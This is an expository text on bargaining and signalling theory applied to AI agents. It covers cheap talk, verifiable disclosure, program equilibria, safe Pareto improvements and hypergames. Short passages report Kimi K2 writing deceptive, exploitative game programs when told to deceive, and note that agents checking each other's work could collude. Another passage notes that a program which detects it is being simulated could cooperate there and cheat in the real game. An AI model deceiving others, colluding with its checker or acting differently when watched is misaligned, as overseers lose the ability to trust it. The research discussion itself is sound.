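Assume that a responder accepts any offer that is at least as good as fighting. If the proposer knew the responder's type, it would offer 1 hour to a weak responder or 4 to a strong one, and they would never fight. If it doesn't know, it can offer 4, which both types accept, and keep 6. It can also offer 1, which leaves it with 9 if the responder is weak but leads to a fight if the responder is strong. If *p* is the probability that the responder is strong, offering 1 gives the proposer an average of

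9(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 9 − 5*p*,

which is more than 6 when *p* is below 0.6. If *p* is 0.3, the proposer can expect 7.5 hours from offering 1, so it will do that, and three encounters in ten will end in a fight. The proposer knows about this risk and accepts it in order to get more from weak responders.

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example, with *p* at 0.3, the proposer makes the same offer every time, and it leads to peace seven times out of ten. An analyst who knows only what the proposer knows can therefore predict how often fights will occur, but not which encounters will end in one.

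Overconfidence can also prevent a settlement. If both people in Fearon's first example were sure of winning, each would value a fight at $80, so no division of the $100 would satisfy both. But Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so this kind of disagreement also requires private information. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about the recent reforms in its own army.

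### Why a bare claim of strength fails

Letting the responder announce its type would not solve the problem, because a weak responder would misreport it. Suppose the proposer raised its offer from 1 hour to 4 whenever it received the message "I restart quickly". A weak responder would also send the message, to get the higher offer. Since every responder would send it, the proposer would learn nothing from it and would go back to offering 1 hour.

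Fearon proves a more general version of this. If announcements don't directly affect either side's payoffs, then in any equilibrium where the proposer doesn't choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever the other side says, and announcements don't change the risk of war. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had written that he expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have had reason to give it even if it had been bluffing.

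### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in a large class of cases no procedure can solve the problem completely, though the agents might do better with a different one, such as reporting to a mediator in confidence. The proof concerns a seller with one indivisible object and a buyer who wants it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within their respective ranges, which overlap. Both traders care only about their average gain.

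Under these conditions, no procedure meets all four requirements: the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, neither trader gains by lying about how much it values the object, neither expects to lose by taking part, and nobody else puts in money. The result covers every form of haggling as well as formal mechanisms, because a mediator could ask both traders for their values and then play their haggling strategies for them. A trader that gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by haggling differently.

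Suppose one agent can sell another an hour of computing time, and each agent's value for the hour is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If they made every worthwhile trade, they would gain an average of $16.67 per meeting between them. But an efficient procedure has to leave the buyer an average gain of at least $16.67 to stop it from understating its value, and leave the seller at least as much to stop it from overstating. Those gains add up to at least $33.33, so someone else would have to contribute at least $16.67 per meeting.

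Without a subsidy, the best the agents can do is to trade only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. They can achieve this by each naming a price at the same moment and trading at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of $40 asks for $51.67 and a buyer with a value of $60 bids $48.33, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of $50. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but these are the trades with the least to gain, so the agents lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

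The theorem doesn't hold if there are only a few possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade happens.

The two agents sharing a machine also have separate types, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but a direct calculation gives a similar limit. If a procedure prevents every fight, both types of responder will make whichever report gets them the most hours, so both must expect the same number. A strong responder can get 4 hours by fighting, so that number must be at least 4, which leaves at most 6 for the proposer. If the proposer refuses to take part and fights, it can expect 7(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 7 − 3*p*, which is more than 6 if *p* is below one third. In that case, no voluntary procedure based on unchecked reports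 can prevent every fight. If *p* is between one third and 0.6, a rule that always gives the responder 4 hours would prevent every fight, but a proposer that is free to choose its offer would rather risk a fight by offering less.

### Signals that separate the types

A strong responder could convince the proposer that it is strong by doing something that a weak one would not find worth copying. Under the original rules, it has no reason to do so, because a proposer that knows the responder is strong will offer exactly 4, the same as the responder would get from a fight. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies this problem in a more general setting, where anyone who learns the other party's type leaves that party with the least it will accept.

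Suppose that the platform running the machine requires the proposer to classify each responder as weak or strong and to share the two saved hours equally. A responder classified as strong gets an offer of 5, and one classified as weak gets an offer of 2. Before bargaining, a responder can complete a series of test restarts. The proposer can see that it completed them, but not how long they took.

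If the proposer mistakes a strong responder for a weak one, the responder will fight and get 4 hours, which is 1 hour less than if it were recognised as strong. A weak responder gains 3 hours by passing for strong. The tests can therefore separate the two types only if they take a strong responder at most 1 hour and a weak one at least 3.

| Hours the tests cost a strong responder | Hours they cost a weak responder | Who gains if the proposer trusts the tests? |
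|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Only strong responders |
| 0.5 | 2 | Both types |
| 2 | 4 | Neither type |

With costs of 0.5 and 4, the game has a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different signals. Strong responders complete the tests, weak ones don't, and nobody fights. But the game also has a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same signal, so the proposer learns nothing. If *p* is 0.3 and the proposer would treat even a responder that completed the tests as weak, no responder completes them. The proposer then treats every responder as weak, and the strong ones fight.

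The proposer's belief in the pooling equilibrium seems perverse, but no evidence contradicts it. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability after an observation, but it is undefined if the observation had a probability of zero. Game theorists therefore add conditions on beliefs, called refinements. Under the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, the proposer has to consider who could gain from the unexpected signal. Even if the tests convinced the proposer that it was strong, a weak responder would end up with 5 − 4 = 1 hour, less than the 2 it gets without them. A strong responder would get 4.5 instead of 4. The proposer should therefore conclude that anyone who completes the tests is strong, which rules out the pooling equilibrium.

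With costs of 0.5 and 2, weak responders have a reason to imitate strong ones, but the tests can still be partly informative. In one equilibrium, which game theorists call semi-separating, strong responders always complete the tests and weak ones do so one time in seven. A responder that has completed the tests is then 75% likely to be strong, so the proposer is indifferent between classifying it as strong or weak. The proposer chooses "strong" two thirds of the time, which makes weak responders indifferent about imitating. Fights occur in 10% of encounters, compared with 30% without the tests.

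Signalling resolve may also make war more likely. Fearon points out that the actions a less determined state would not copy, such as mobilising troops, often create a real risk of war.

### Spence's job applicants

The economist Michael Spence introduced this kind of model in 1973 to explain why employers might pay educated workers more even if education taught nothing useful. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount *y* of education costs a less able worker *y* and an able one *y*/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least one unit of education and 1 to everyone else, only able workers will get it, since one unit costs them half of what they gain in wages but costs less able workers the whole gain.

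Able workers end up with 1.5 and less able ones with 1. When half the workers are able, employers who ignored education would pay everyone the average wage of 1.5, so the signal leaves able workers no better off and makes the others worse off. When more than half are able, the signal makes both groups worse off. Separation is more useful for the two agents sharing a machine, because half an hour of testing prevents a fight that would waste two hours.

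### Coarse but honest messages

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982, in the standard model of cheap talk, that free messages can carry information if the parties' interests are close enough. Suppose an agent tells a scheduler how much memory its job needs, and every amount from 0 to 100 GB is equally likely. The scheduler wants to assign exactly what the job needs. The agent wants an extra 10 GB as a safety margin, but no more, because its client pays for unused memory. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the amount assigned and the amount it prefers.

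Exact reports don't work, because an agent that needed 40 GB would ask for 50 if the scheduler believed it. But suppose the agent can say only "small", meaning less than 30 GB, or "large", and the scheduler allocates the average need in that group, which is 15 or 65 GB. An agent that needs 25 GB would like 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it says "small". An agent that needs 35 GB would like 45, which is closer to 65, so it says "large". The agent can't exaggerate slightly, and saying "large" when it needs less than 30 GB would get it much more memory than it wants.

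The more the agent's interests differ from the scheduler's, the less it can communicate. With a safety margin of 2 GB, the agent can honestly use up to five different messages; with 10 GB, only two; and with 25 GB or more, none. There is also always an equilibrium in which the scheduler ignores the messages and the agent has no reason to choose them carefully.

The claim "I restart quickly" is not credible because weak and strong responders both want the largest possible offer. An agent with a small job, by contrast, doesn't want 65 GB. Free messages can help in some kinds of bargaining. Fearon cites a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which a party can use them to show credibly that it is willing to negotiate seriously.

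### Proof and silence

A sender that can prove what it says doesn't need a costly signal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) summarises a well-known result, published separately by Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman in 1981: under a range of conditions, if players can prove their private information, everyone acts as if all of it were public. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose agents have reliability scores from 1 to 10, and each can prove its own. If clients assumed that silent agents had the average score of 5.5, every agent with 6 or more would prove its score. The average among the rest would then be 3, so agents with 4 or 5 would prove theirs too, and so on until only agents with a score of 1 had no reason to prove it. Clients could therefore infer that a silent agent had a low score. In Mattsson and colleagues' example of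 an AI that could speak only in public, the attacker made the same kind of inference from the AI's silence.

Unravelling can fail if proof takes a lot of resources to produce or if the sender might not have any. A strong responder that has lost its restart logs looks just like a weak one that is hiding them. *From Design to Disclosure* also finds that, in some equilibria, a sender that can provide evidence is worse off than if it had none.

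A sender can commit in advance to a rule for what it will report. This makes the sender more believable when its messages can't be checked, but when they can be, it lets the sender withhold information that would otherwise come out. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested both cases in the laboratory and found that people responded to commitment broadly as the theory predicts, though not all of them did.

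### What AI agents could show each other

One possible costly signal between software agents is a deposit. A responder that claims to be strong leaves some of its hours with the platform, which later tests the responder and keeps the hours if it fails. If 70% of weak responders and 10% of strong ones fail the test, a deposit of 5 hours separates the two types, because weak responders lose an average of 3.5 hours and strong ones 0.5. If 30% of strong responders failed, no deposit would work. Making weak responders lose the necessary 3 hours on average would take a deposit of about 4.3 hours, and strong ones would then lose about 1.3, which is too much. Weak responders have to fail the test at least three times as often as strong ones, whatever the size of the deposit.

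A track record is a signal that an agent has already done the work to earn, subject to the usual limits of reputation. If a developer has since replaced the underlying model, the record may be weak evidence about the new one, because the old version earned it.

Agents could also disclose their logs. A cryptographic commitment scheme, which *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines for a single bit, lets a sender lock in a value without revealing it. When the sender reveals the value later, the receiver can check that it hasn't changed. An agent could lock in its log entries every day and reveal only the ones that become relevant to a dispute. The commitment would stop the agent from rewriting entries afterwards, but not from recording false ones.

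An agent could disclose one program and run another. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program is running inside. They are practical for language models, reducing performance by no more than about 7% on one type of Nvidia chip. However, researchers have extracted secrets from them by observing timing and patterns of memory access. A valid proof can establish exactly which neural network is running, but the other agent still has to work out how that network will behave.

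An agent can also use true information to influence another agent's choice. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which player A judges each move by its worst possible result. Player B truthfully commits to how it will respond to one of A's moves. This rules out that move's worst result, so A chooses the move, and B gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

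### Disclosure with conditions attached

Evidence often reveals more than its owner wants. Suppose the logs that prove a responder's strength also show which process its job depends on, and a proposer that saw them could disable that process and take 3 more hours. A strong responder that shared its logs would get 5 − 3 = 2 hours, less than the 4 it gets by fighting, so it withholds them and the agents fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton give a similar example, in which a country could let inspectors verify its army's strength, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable to a surprise attack.

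Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other players' devices before it discloses anything or acts. The responder's device opens the logs only if the proposer's device will then offer 5 hours and leave the process alone. If one player submits a device other than the agreed one, the other players' devices disclose nothing to that player and keep its payoff as low as they can.

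DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, any achievable set of payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player expects at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition, even in trading problems like Myerson and Satterthwaite's. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply here because the devices act on verified facts, so nobody needs an incentive to report honestly. The theorem doesn't show that agents will reach efficient agreements, since it also allows many inefficient and one-sided outcomes.

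The assumptions are demanding. Players can withhold information but can't fake it, their devices are readable and binding, they start from the same probabilities, and they can all observe a shared random signal. In the basic theorem, the devices also cooperate only if every other player uses exactly the expected device. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore construct a more flexible program, which simulates the other programs and cooperates if they would cooperate with it. Each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, so that the programs don't simulate each other forever. A player can gain by cheating, but by no more than the largest payoff in the game times ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), or about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%. The programs also must not be able to detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that detected a simulation could cooperate there and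 cheat in the real game.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for this, and present it as an ideal to work towards. One obstacle is that an agent's code may itself contain the private information it wants to protect. They suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the devices haven't agreed to disclose. Schlegel and Sun propose something similar for trade in information, where a buyer wants to see the information before paying but then has no reason to pay. An AI buyer could inspect the information in a sealed environment and provably forget it if it decided not to buy. Another obstacle is that commitments may be encoded in neural network parameters, so agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments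 unless the developers coordinated.

### When AI makes signals cheap

AI can also make signals less informative. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can buy AI help to produce something like a cover letter. The employer sees the letter but not how the applicant produced it. Less able applicants save more effort by using AI, so the difference in effort that made a good letter informative shrinks.

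In Spence's example, suppose AI reduces the cost of a unit of signal from 1 to 0.4 for a less able worker and from 0.5 to 0.3 for an able one. A less able worker would still gain 1 from imitation, so deterring it now takes 2.5 units of signal instead of 1. Able workers therefore spend 0.75 on the signal instead of 0.5, even though each unit costs them less. Vaccari proves that AI can leave society worse off in this way even when the signals still reveal everyone's ability. This result depends partly on his assumption that the letters have no value except as signals.

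AI can also remove all the information that letters carry about ability. If standing out requires a very long letter, able applicants may prefer to send the same letter as everyone else, and the less able applicants then buy AI help. This outcome may be profitable for a single AI provider. In the model, competition between providers with the same technology supports full information, but if each had to pay to develop the technology first, there might be only one provider.

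Employers can instead use evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial. In the model, longer trials can prevent everyone from sending the same signals, but requiring a minimum length can also reduce what the employer learns, because a provider that used to serve able applicants may switch to helping less able ones imitate them. Vaccari cites studies which find that written applications have become less informative, including one in which employers began to rely more on work histories. Software agents that judge each other by written self-descriptions would have the same problem, because a weak agent can write a fluent account of its own reliability about as easily as a strong one.

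### Whether learning programs find the signals

In a signalling equilibrium, the sender and the receiver each rely on the other to use the signal in the expected way. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) examines whether programs that gradually adjust their behaviour to increase their payoffs will reach such an equilibrium. The researchers tested four learning methods on small games with two types, two signals and two responses, using 50 random starting points for each combination. One of the methods was proximal policy optimisation, a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

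The results depended mainly on whether an equilibrium was strict, meaning that each type has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best response to every signal. In games with only one strict equilibrium, all four methods found it almost every time. In a game modelled on Spence's, which has both a separating and a pooling equilibrium that are strict, they almost always reached one of the two, and the starting point determined which. Both equilibria are also strict when test restarts take 0.5 and 4 hours. The intuitive criterion rules out the pooling equilibrium, but learning programs don't reason about what an unexpected signal might mean, so if they start out ignoring the tests, they may continue to do so.

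The methods did much worse on a game whose only equilibrium is semi-separating. Three never reached it, while the fourth, which adjusts to predicted next payoffs, reached it every time. If imitation is only moderately hard, agents that learn from each other may therefore never settle on how far to trust a signal.

Sahitaj and colleagues also prove that two standard families of learning methods converge to a strict equilibrium in which every signal is used, if they start close enough to it. The range of starting points the proof covers may shrink if one type is rare, because even a few imitators then greatly change what the receiver should infer from that type's signal. If each type prefers its own signal however the receiver responds, the game has only one equilibrium, and the average behaviour of suitable learners approaches it from any starting point. But in that case the sender has no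 reason to lie, so this result doesn't cover bargaining, where a weak responder gains by passing for strong.

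## Theory: where AI systems differ from the standard player

The models so far assume that players choose independently, cannot see each other's reasoning, have fixed payoffs and agree on which game they are playing. These assumptions simplify even human behavior, but software can depart from them much further. A developer can run a thousand copies of one program, publish its code, or change its goals by editing a sentence of its instructions.

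### Copies that choose alike

Suppose both agents in the shared queue run on the same language model. Each gets 3 if both tag their jobs "normal" and 2 if both choose "urgent". If they differ, the urgent one gets 4 and the other gets 1. Agent A thinks that B will make the same choice as A with probability *p*, whichever tag A picks. A can then expect

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from "normal" and

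2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p* from "urgent",

so "normal" is better if *p* is above ¾. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the rest of the world, including what a copy will do.

Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice. A's tag has no effect on B's, so a causal reasoner uses the same probability *q* that B chooses "normal" in both calculations. "Normal" is then worth 1 + 2*q* and "urgent" 2 + 2*q*, so "urgent" is better by 1 whatever *q* is, even if B is an exact copy of A. A causal reasoner would say the evidential calculation is wrong to change the probability of B choosing "normal" from *p* to 1 − *p* when A changes its own tag.

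Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that philosophers have disagreed about evidential and causal decision theory since Robert Nozick pointed out the conflict between them in 1969. Two evidential copies get 3 each and two causal copies get 2 each, which seems to favour the evidential side. Causal theorists reply that each evidential copy could have gained 1 more by choosing "urgent", given what the other did. Software agents could meet near-copies of themselves every day, which people almost never do.

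Frequent agreement between two agents doesn't show that one's choice is evidence about the other's. If two unrelated agents each choose "urgent" 95% of the time, they will match about 90% of the time by chance. For an evidential reasoner, the better choice depends instead on the probability *a* that B chooses "normal" if A does, and the probability *b* that B chooses "urgent" if A does. "Normal" is better only if *a* + *b* is above 1.5, and for unrelated agents the sum is exactly 1. If A already knows that its model leans towards "urgent", A's own choice may reveal little more about B.

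Similarity between players helps in some games and hurts in others. Two copies of a system that meet in a corridor will keep to the same side and pass. Ten copies that notice a failing database may all repair it or all wait, unless each has its own source of random numbers. Suppose they play a volunteer's dilemma in which everyone gains 10 if anyone volunteers, and each volunteer loses 2. Ten copies that follow evidential decision theory and have separate random numbers would each volunteer 35% of the time, compared with 16% for standard players, because each treats its own probability of volunteering as everyone's. The chance that nobody volunteers would fall from 17% to about 1%.

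The training method partly determines whether an agent behaves like an evidential or a causal reasoner. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite one common kind of reinforcement learning that leads to more causal behaviour, and several other methods that lead to evidential behaviour. An August 2026 experiment examined how similarity affects language models, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude models have made identical choices.

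### Programs that read each other

Even a causal reasoner can arrive at "normal" if the agents can read each other's code. Suppose each owner submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing a tag. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium of this larger game a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative program chooses "normal" if the other program's code is identical to its own, and "urgent" otherwise. If both owners submit it, each gets 3. An owner who submits anything else will face "urgent" and get at most 2, so neither gains by switching. The argument doesn't need evidential reasoning, because an owner's choice of program affects what the other program does.

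This equilibrium is fragile because one extra space in the code would end cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two AI-run charitable funds whose programs might differ simply because the funds support different causes.

A more robust program works like DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulating program. It usually simulates the other program and copies its choice, but with a small probability ε it chooses "normal" without simulating anything. If two such programs meet and ε is 1%, the chain of simulations is about 100 programs long on average. The last one chooses "normal", and all the others copy it. But with three players, each program has to simulate two others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.98 in this case, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially.

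A program can also look for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will choose "normal" against it, then choose "normal" if it finds one and "urgent" if it doesn't. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Andrew Critch and others that two such programs will both choose "normal" if the maximum length is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other will find a proof.

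The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs choose 'normal'". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and choose "normal", which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement.

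Developers don't all have to pick the same method for their programs to cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a program that simulates its opponent and one that searches for proofs about its opponent also cooperate with each other in equilibrium.

Agents based on neural networks are much harder to read than these short programs. An agent may often know only that the other belongs to the same model family. That isn't enough, because an owner could take a model from the family, make it always choose "urgent", and get 4. Suppose inspection catches this change with probability *d*, and an agent that detects it responds with "urgent". Cheating then yields 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, which is no more than 3 if *d* is at least one half. Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency more generally and find in experiments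 on the prisoner's dilemma that more transparency leads to more cooperation. They point out that this is unwelcome when one agent is supposed to check another's work, because the agents would then be colluding.

An agent whose code others can run also has to consider that it may be inside a simulation. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, player 1 can give $10 to player 2. The money triples to $30, and player 2 can then return any amount. Normally player 2 would keep all $30, so player 1 gives nothing. But suppose player 1 first simulates player 2 and gives the money only if the simulation returns $15. If player 2 can't tell the simulation from reality, it does better to return $15 and keep the other $15, because a program that keeps everything never gets the money.

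### When the agents want different good outcomes

Reading code may not be enough to reach an agreement in chicken, because the owners can disagree about what would happen without one. Suppose someone offers each of the two agents sharing a machine's memory a sure payoff of 5 instead of playing. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) poses a similar choice. An agent that expects the mixed equilibrium, worth 4.67, will accept. An agent that expects the other to swerve will refuse, because it hopes to get 7. If both agents expect the other to swerve, no agreement will look good to both.

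*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how programs that can read each other may still fail to coordinate. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to client 1 and 1 to client 2, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both clients get 0. Before the programs read each other, each client must choose either a stubborn program, which always picks the client's favourite slot, or a flexible one, which picks that slot unless the other program is stubborn, in which case it accepts the other client's favourite. If client 1 thinks the other program is flexible with probability *r* and otherwise stubborn, a stubborn program has an expected value of 3*r* and a flexible one 1 − *r*. Client 1 will therefore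 choose a stubborn program if *r* is above one quarter. If client 2 reasons the same way, both programs are stubborn and there is no meeting.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, however the agents would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with an example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, and war follows if both representatives send troops to claim the desert. The countries could instead tell their representatives to make their claims without troops, but to treat a clash of claims as if it were a war. The representatives then have the same reasons to hold back as before, but a clash does no damage.

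The same method works for the two agents sharing a machine. Replacing the crash with a slowdown worth 3 to each owner would normally turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. But the owners can instruct their agents to value a slowdown at 0, the same as a crash. The agents then play the original game of chicken, while each owner gets 3 whenever both agents go straight. In the mixed equilibrium, this raises each owner's expected payoff from 4.67 to 5. Each owner's instruction has to depend on the other owner giving the same one. Otherwise, one owner could let their agent value the slowdown at 3, so that it always went straight and the other agent swerved.

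Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives will play two games with the same structure in the same way and have no conflicting interests of their own. The second assumption is demanding for AI agents, because an agent must keep treating a harmless slowdown as a disaster even if it understands why it was told to, and the other side must be able to check that it does.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a binding agreement that leaves the agents' values unchanged. The players write their moves on paper, and the agreement translates each pair of moves into real actions and payments. This rescales each player's payoffs so that the player's incentives stay the same but no outcome gets worse. The memory game has no improvement of this kind, because "both swerve" already gives the highest total payoff and each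 player has some outcomes that are better than it and some that are worse. The players can get around this by selling a bet to an outsider, if their payoffs work like money.

To do this, they agree that both jobs will always run in reduced form, which earns 12 in total. Each player gets the payoff that their written moves would have earned in the original game, and the outsider gets the rest. If both write "straight", each player gets 0 and the outsider gets all 12. If only one does, the outsider gets 3. An outsider who expects the mixed equilibrium would pay up to 2.67 for this bet. If the players split that sum, each can expect 6 instead of 4.67. The scheme requires that the outsider can't influence the players' moves and that the players don't learn the price until they have moved.

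One objection to safe Pareto improvements is that agreeing to make conflict less harmful encourages greedier demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on conflict between AI systems, gives the example of an agent that demands 60% of a resource because it expects such an agreement, rather than the 50% it would otherwise demand. An opponent that foresees this may refuse to join. The agent could promise that its demand won't depend on whether the opponent joins, but the opponent would then need to verify what the agent would have demanded without the agreement.

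The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in randomly generated games that allowing payments makes improvements much more common but tends to make choosing between them harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. If the programs' original choices lead to a wasteful outcome, each program proposes a replacement, and they adopt it if the proposals match. The two stubborn assistants could agree on slot 3 and get 1 each, which is no worse for either client than giving in completely. Each client is willing to renegotiate at least this far under certain assumptions about the clients' beliefs, including that neither expects the other's program to punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

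The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway. It worries mainly that agents or their developers will first make commitments that rule out such improvements, which could easily happen in a commitment race.

### Payoffs that change with the prompt

A software agent's payoffs may differ from its owner's, so *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models people as principals and the machines that act for them as separate agents. A language-model agent's goals come from its training and prompt, and may shift with the context. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had one model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated games under three instructions. When told to use deception where it helped, the model wrote the most programs designed to exploit the opponent, and only these programs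 used feints. When told to avoid deception, it relied more on defensive measures and on imitating the opponent.

A small change in an agent's goals can reverse a prediction. Suppose each agent in the queue game values the other's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own. If the other chooses "normal", "normal" is worth 3 + 3*w* and "urgent" is worth 4 + *w*. If the other chooses "urgent", "normal" is worth 1 + 4*w* and "urgent" is worth 2 + 2*w*. In both cases, "normal" is better if *w* is above one half. If a sentence about being considerate raised *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 for both agents, the only equilibrium would change from both choosing "urgent" to both choosing "normal".

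Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which agents that nearly share our goals still produce the worst possible result. Two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. People care only about the overall quality, which is the lower of the two. Each agent values the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. An agent can gain in the same way by dropping one level from any tie above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. If the bonuses were 1.9 and 0.95 instead, a tie at any level, including 7, would be an equilibrium.

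An equilibrium prediction for language-model agents therefore describes choices from which no agent would gain by deviating, provided that training, prompt and context give the agents the assumed payoffs. An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs can treat them as hidden types. If *w* is above one half in 30% of contexts, two agents in unrelated contexts will both choose "normal" 9% of the time, while two agents that always share a context will do so 30% of the time. But if rewording the prompt reverses an agent's preferences, no single payoff table describes that agent, and a prediction may hold for only one wording.

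Shifting goals also weaken cooperation in repeated games. In the queue game, an agreement to use "normal" until someone cheats holds if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Suppose that in each round, with probability *h*, an update or a long conversation changes an agent's goals and ends cooperation for good. The condition becomes δ(1 − *h*) ≥ 0.5, so unstable goals have the same effect as impatience. If δ is 0.55, a 10% chance of change per round is enough to make the agreement fail.

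### Different pictures of the same game

The usual models of hidden information assume that a player who doesn't know which game it is in considers every possibility. But an agent may not know that its view of the game is wrong or that others have a different one. Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to model such cases by giving each player its own subjective game. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) distinguishes several levels of hypergame. At level 0, all players see the same game. At level 1, their views differ, but each assumes the others see the same game it does. At level 2, they also have beliefs about each other's views.

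Suppose agents A and B share the machine that crashes when both jobs run in full. A knows this and assumes B does too, so it visibly removes its own ability to swerve and expects B to give way. B wrongly believes that running both jobs in full will only slow the machine down, leaving each agent with a payoff of 3, and assumes A believes the same. B expects A to go straight and does the same, because 3 is better than the 2 it would get by swerving. The machine crashes and both get 0. A may conclude that B is reckless, although B chose the best action in the game it thought it was playing.

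In Trencsenyi's terms, the crash is a weak hypergame equilibrium, because each agent's action belongs to some equilibrium of its own subjective game. It isn't a strong one, which would require the pair of actions to be an equilibrium in both agents' games. B would have swerved if it had put the chance of a crash above one in three. B would have reason to doubt an unsupported warning from A, but a record of the machine's memory limit could convince it.

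Trencsenyi uses the fall of France in 1940 as an example of one side understanding the other's mistake. The French command considered German attacks on the fortified Maginot Line or in the north, but not through the difficult terrain of the Ardennes. Given the attacks it considered, reinforcing the north was rational. In Trencsenyi's reconstruction, which follows an analysis by Bennett and Malcolm Dando, the Germans knew where the French troops would go, so they attacked through the Ardennes.

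An analyst who is free to choose how each player sees the game can explain almost any outcome with a hypergame. Trencsenyi's program finds 16 combinations of subjective games that make mutual cooperation rational in a single prisoner's dilemma. An investigator who wants to explain a crash between two agents as a misunderstanding therefore needs separate evidence of what each agent believed, such as its prompt or the documentation it had read.

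## Programs trained to play games

Programs trained to play games can show whether self-play still works outside two-player zero-sum games. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2023, so they don't show how capable programs are today. They are still useful because some of the programs' failures came from the structure of the games, which faster computers don't change.

### Six-player poker

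In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Earlier poker programs had succeeded only in two-player versions. Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained Pluribus with counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies the idea of regret to games with many moves. Pluribus began by playing at random against copies of itself. After a practice hand, it calculated how much better each rejected action would have done, and it then chose the actions with the most accumulated regret more often. With six players, this method is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium.

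Training Pluribus took eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, it refined its strategy by searching ahead, but it never adapted to its opponents. To avoid giving away its cards, it worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding before acting on the one it had.

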